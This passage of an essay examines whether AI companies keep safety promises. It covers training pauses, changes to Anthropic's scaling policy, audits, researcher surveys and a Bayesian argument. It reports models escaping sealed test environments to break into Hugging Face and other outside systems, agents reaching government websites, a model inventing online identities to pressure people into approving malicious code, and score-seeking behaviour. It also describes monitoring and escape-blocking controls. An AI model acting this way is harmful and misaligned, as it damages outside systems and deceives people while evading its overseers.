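Both companies also stopped some training. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time of its most advanced models.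 It promised to resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

These training pauses are better evidence about the last step than a cancelled release is, because a company could create a superintelligence without selling it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Such a pause does not by itself stop a company from training more capable models or using them for its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

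Outsiders had trouble even telling which companies were pausing. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused for several weeks, following incidents reported in late July. That pause may well have been under way when Anthropic made its August statement.

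### Models that broke into real systems

The training pauses followed failures by the same companies. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems, because a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, believed from the start that it was in a simulation and kept believing it despite evidence that its surroundings were real. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code for an open-source project, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

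Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended.

Nobody intended these incidents, and the investigators did not find models plotting to take over. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score rather than following a long-term plan. But the incidents are poor evidence for the careful-builder argument, which requires builders to be competent as well as well-meaning. Testing a dangerous model in a sealed environment is among the most basic precautions, and several leading companies failed at it within a few months. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models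 could use tools.

OpenAI and Anthropic made substantial fixes. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the run. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the July reports. Both companies asked METR to review what had happened.

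### Promises that changed

Anthropic's best-known promise is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate protection.

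Anthropic had already missed a deadline under its policy and loosened some requirements in small ways before 2026. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of changes that it had finished a round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the company put its stricter security standard into effect for the first time. That same month, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a state.

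In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The new version distinguishes between what the company plans to do whatever happens and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) gave fuller reasons when it announced the change. Tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. For example, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. One company alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection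 against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so weakly that it would always meet them. It said that doing so would have betrayed the policy's purpose and that admitting the problem was more honest. Its main argument, repeated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. But it also concedes there that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to face the kind of pressure the promise was meant to withstand.

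Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion is too strong. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training with public goals, but it did pause training in the same year. It met one of the goals about three months early by building an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the date as 6 October). In August it published a long *Risk Report* (2026), as the new policy requires. Version 3.4 of the policy, still in force in early December, contains commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions.

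OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 safety framework that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). In 2023, the company had promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research never received that computing power. The team broke up that year after its leaders left.

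### Why a company might pause anyway

Conscience may have been one reason for OpenAI to slow down in August, but it had several others. Just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down, according to TechSpot. Several senior people working on safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave unless there was a pause. By September OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while Altman was discussing a joint safety pause with rivals.

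The reason a company pauses may not matter to the public, but it matters to anyone who wants to trust the company with the last step because of its character. If OpenAI slowed down because a senator threatened it, that supports using threats rather than relying on the company's character.

The pauses also cost little compared with what the companies had at stake. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is 0.0015% of the roughly trillion-dollar valuation at which the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares. Delays and extra monitoring cost more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says the new security work brought "great cost and delays".

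Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its restraint so far. The company went public on 19 November and announced its pause in releases eleven days later. Fortune reported that by 4 December its shares were about 45% above the offer price. But many things affect the price of newly listed shares, and the pause was only days old. Shareholders would be much more likely to object to a year-long pause while a rival sold a better model.

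In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and said it would not take anybody's shares. Kokotajlo's refusal is perhaps the nearest thing in AI to Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, and it had more effect because the public found out about it.

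### Outside checks

If good intentions fade under pressure, someone outside the company has to notice. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Sincere, careful builders would support such a mechanism, but endorsing one that does not exist yet requires no sacrifice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

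Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

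An auditor that a company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem. It requires outside reviewers to be free of major conflicts of interest, and since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in its governance, has had the power to approve reviewers and request reviews. Reviewers also need access to confidential evidence, as METR had.

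Some of the voluntary practices are becoming legal duties. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. Having to publish a safety plan makes it harder for a company to abandon the plan quietly, but the company can still write a weak one.

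Employees often learn of a broken promise before any auditor does. California's law forbids companies from punishing staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. But its strongest protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may have less protection. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation, which it expanded in 2026 to let staff ask informally whether something breaks its rules. Even with such protection, employees may hesitate to speak up for fear of losing friends or future work, as some of the physicists who talked to Rotblat did.

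### What AI researchers think they owe

Surveys of AI researchers mostly find that they want more caution in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. It asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% answered more or much more. The question is about society's priorities, so a researcher could answer "more" and see no reason to change her own work.

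An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), dealt more directly with professional duty. It received answers from 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, about 17% of those contacted. Most thought that institutions working on machine learning should review research for possible harms before publishing it. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on weapons that choose and kill their own targets, but objected much less to other military work such as logistics. Like Wiener, they seem to think that a researcher's responsibility depends on how her work will be used.

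In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to seek things like power and their own survival. If Jonas was right that builders have a duty to seek knowledge that matches their power, many of these experts had accepted a duty they had not yet carried out. However, the sample is small, and someone can understand the danger without knowing the term.

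Academic writing shows a clearer split over who should be in charge. *Discourse analysis of academic debate of ethics for AGI* (Graham, 2022) compared what technical researchers and people in philosophy and related fields had published on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human abilities). Both groups treated reducing existential risk as the central problem and thought people have obligations to future generations. The technical writers leaned towards government by experts, while the philosophical writers preferred democratic control and trusted predictions about when such AI would arrive less. Technical writers may know things about the machines that voters do not, but they also belong to the profession that would gain power if experts decided. Graham studied people who chose to publish on ethics, and they may not be typical of either field.

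None of these studies asked researchers what they would give up. The Chicago poll of 1945 at least asked people building a particular weapon what they wanted done with it. A comparable poll today would ask an AI company's staff whether they would refuse to work on a training run that could produce a superintelligence, and on what evidence.

### Evidence about a step nobody has taken

A company's behaviour in easy cases is weak evidence of how it will behave in hard ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or to only want to look careful. A careful company would pause in 90% of cases where pausing is easy, and the other kind would pause in 70%, because it makes a good impression. After five such pauses in a row, the odds that the company is careful are (0.9/0.7)⁵, or about 3.5 to 1, a 78% chance.

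Suppose instead that the outsider sees a single pause that loses the company its lead. If a truly careful company would accept that loss 80% of the time and the other kind 10% of the time, the odds that the company is truly careful are 8 to 1, or 89%. That one pause would be better evidence than five that sacrificed little. OpenAI gave up more by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than companies gave up in most of what they did in 2026, but it stayed among the leaders.

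Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because a company that breaks a promise under mild pressure will probably break one under severe pressure. Dropping a promise openly and in advance, as Anthropic did, is less damning, since even a careful company might refuse to promise what it could not do alone. But without the promise, nobody can predict from the policy what Anthropic will do when a rival is about to overtake it.

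Even a company that has always kept its word may not recognise when a promise applies, or may be wrong about how safe its machine is. The staff who ran the tests in July 2026 were trying to find out how dangerous their models were, and thought they had contained them. The companies could study those failures and fix their systems afterwards. A company could give better evidence in advance that it will keep its word by letting an outside body stop its largest training runs, and agreeing to this before it knows whether it will want to continue.
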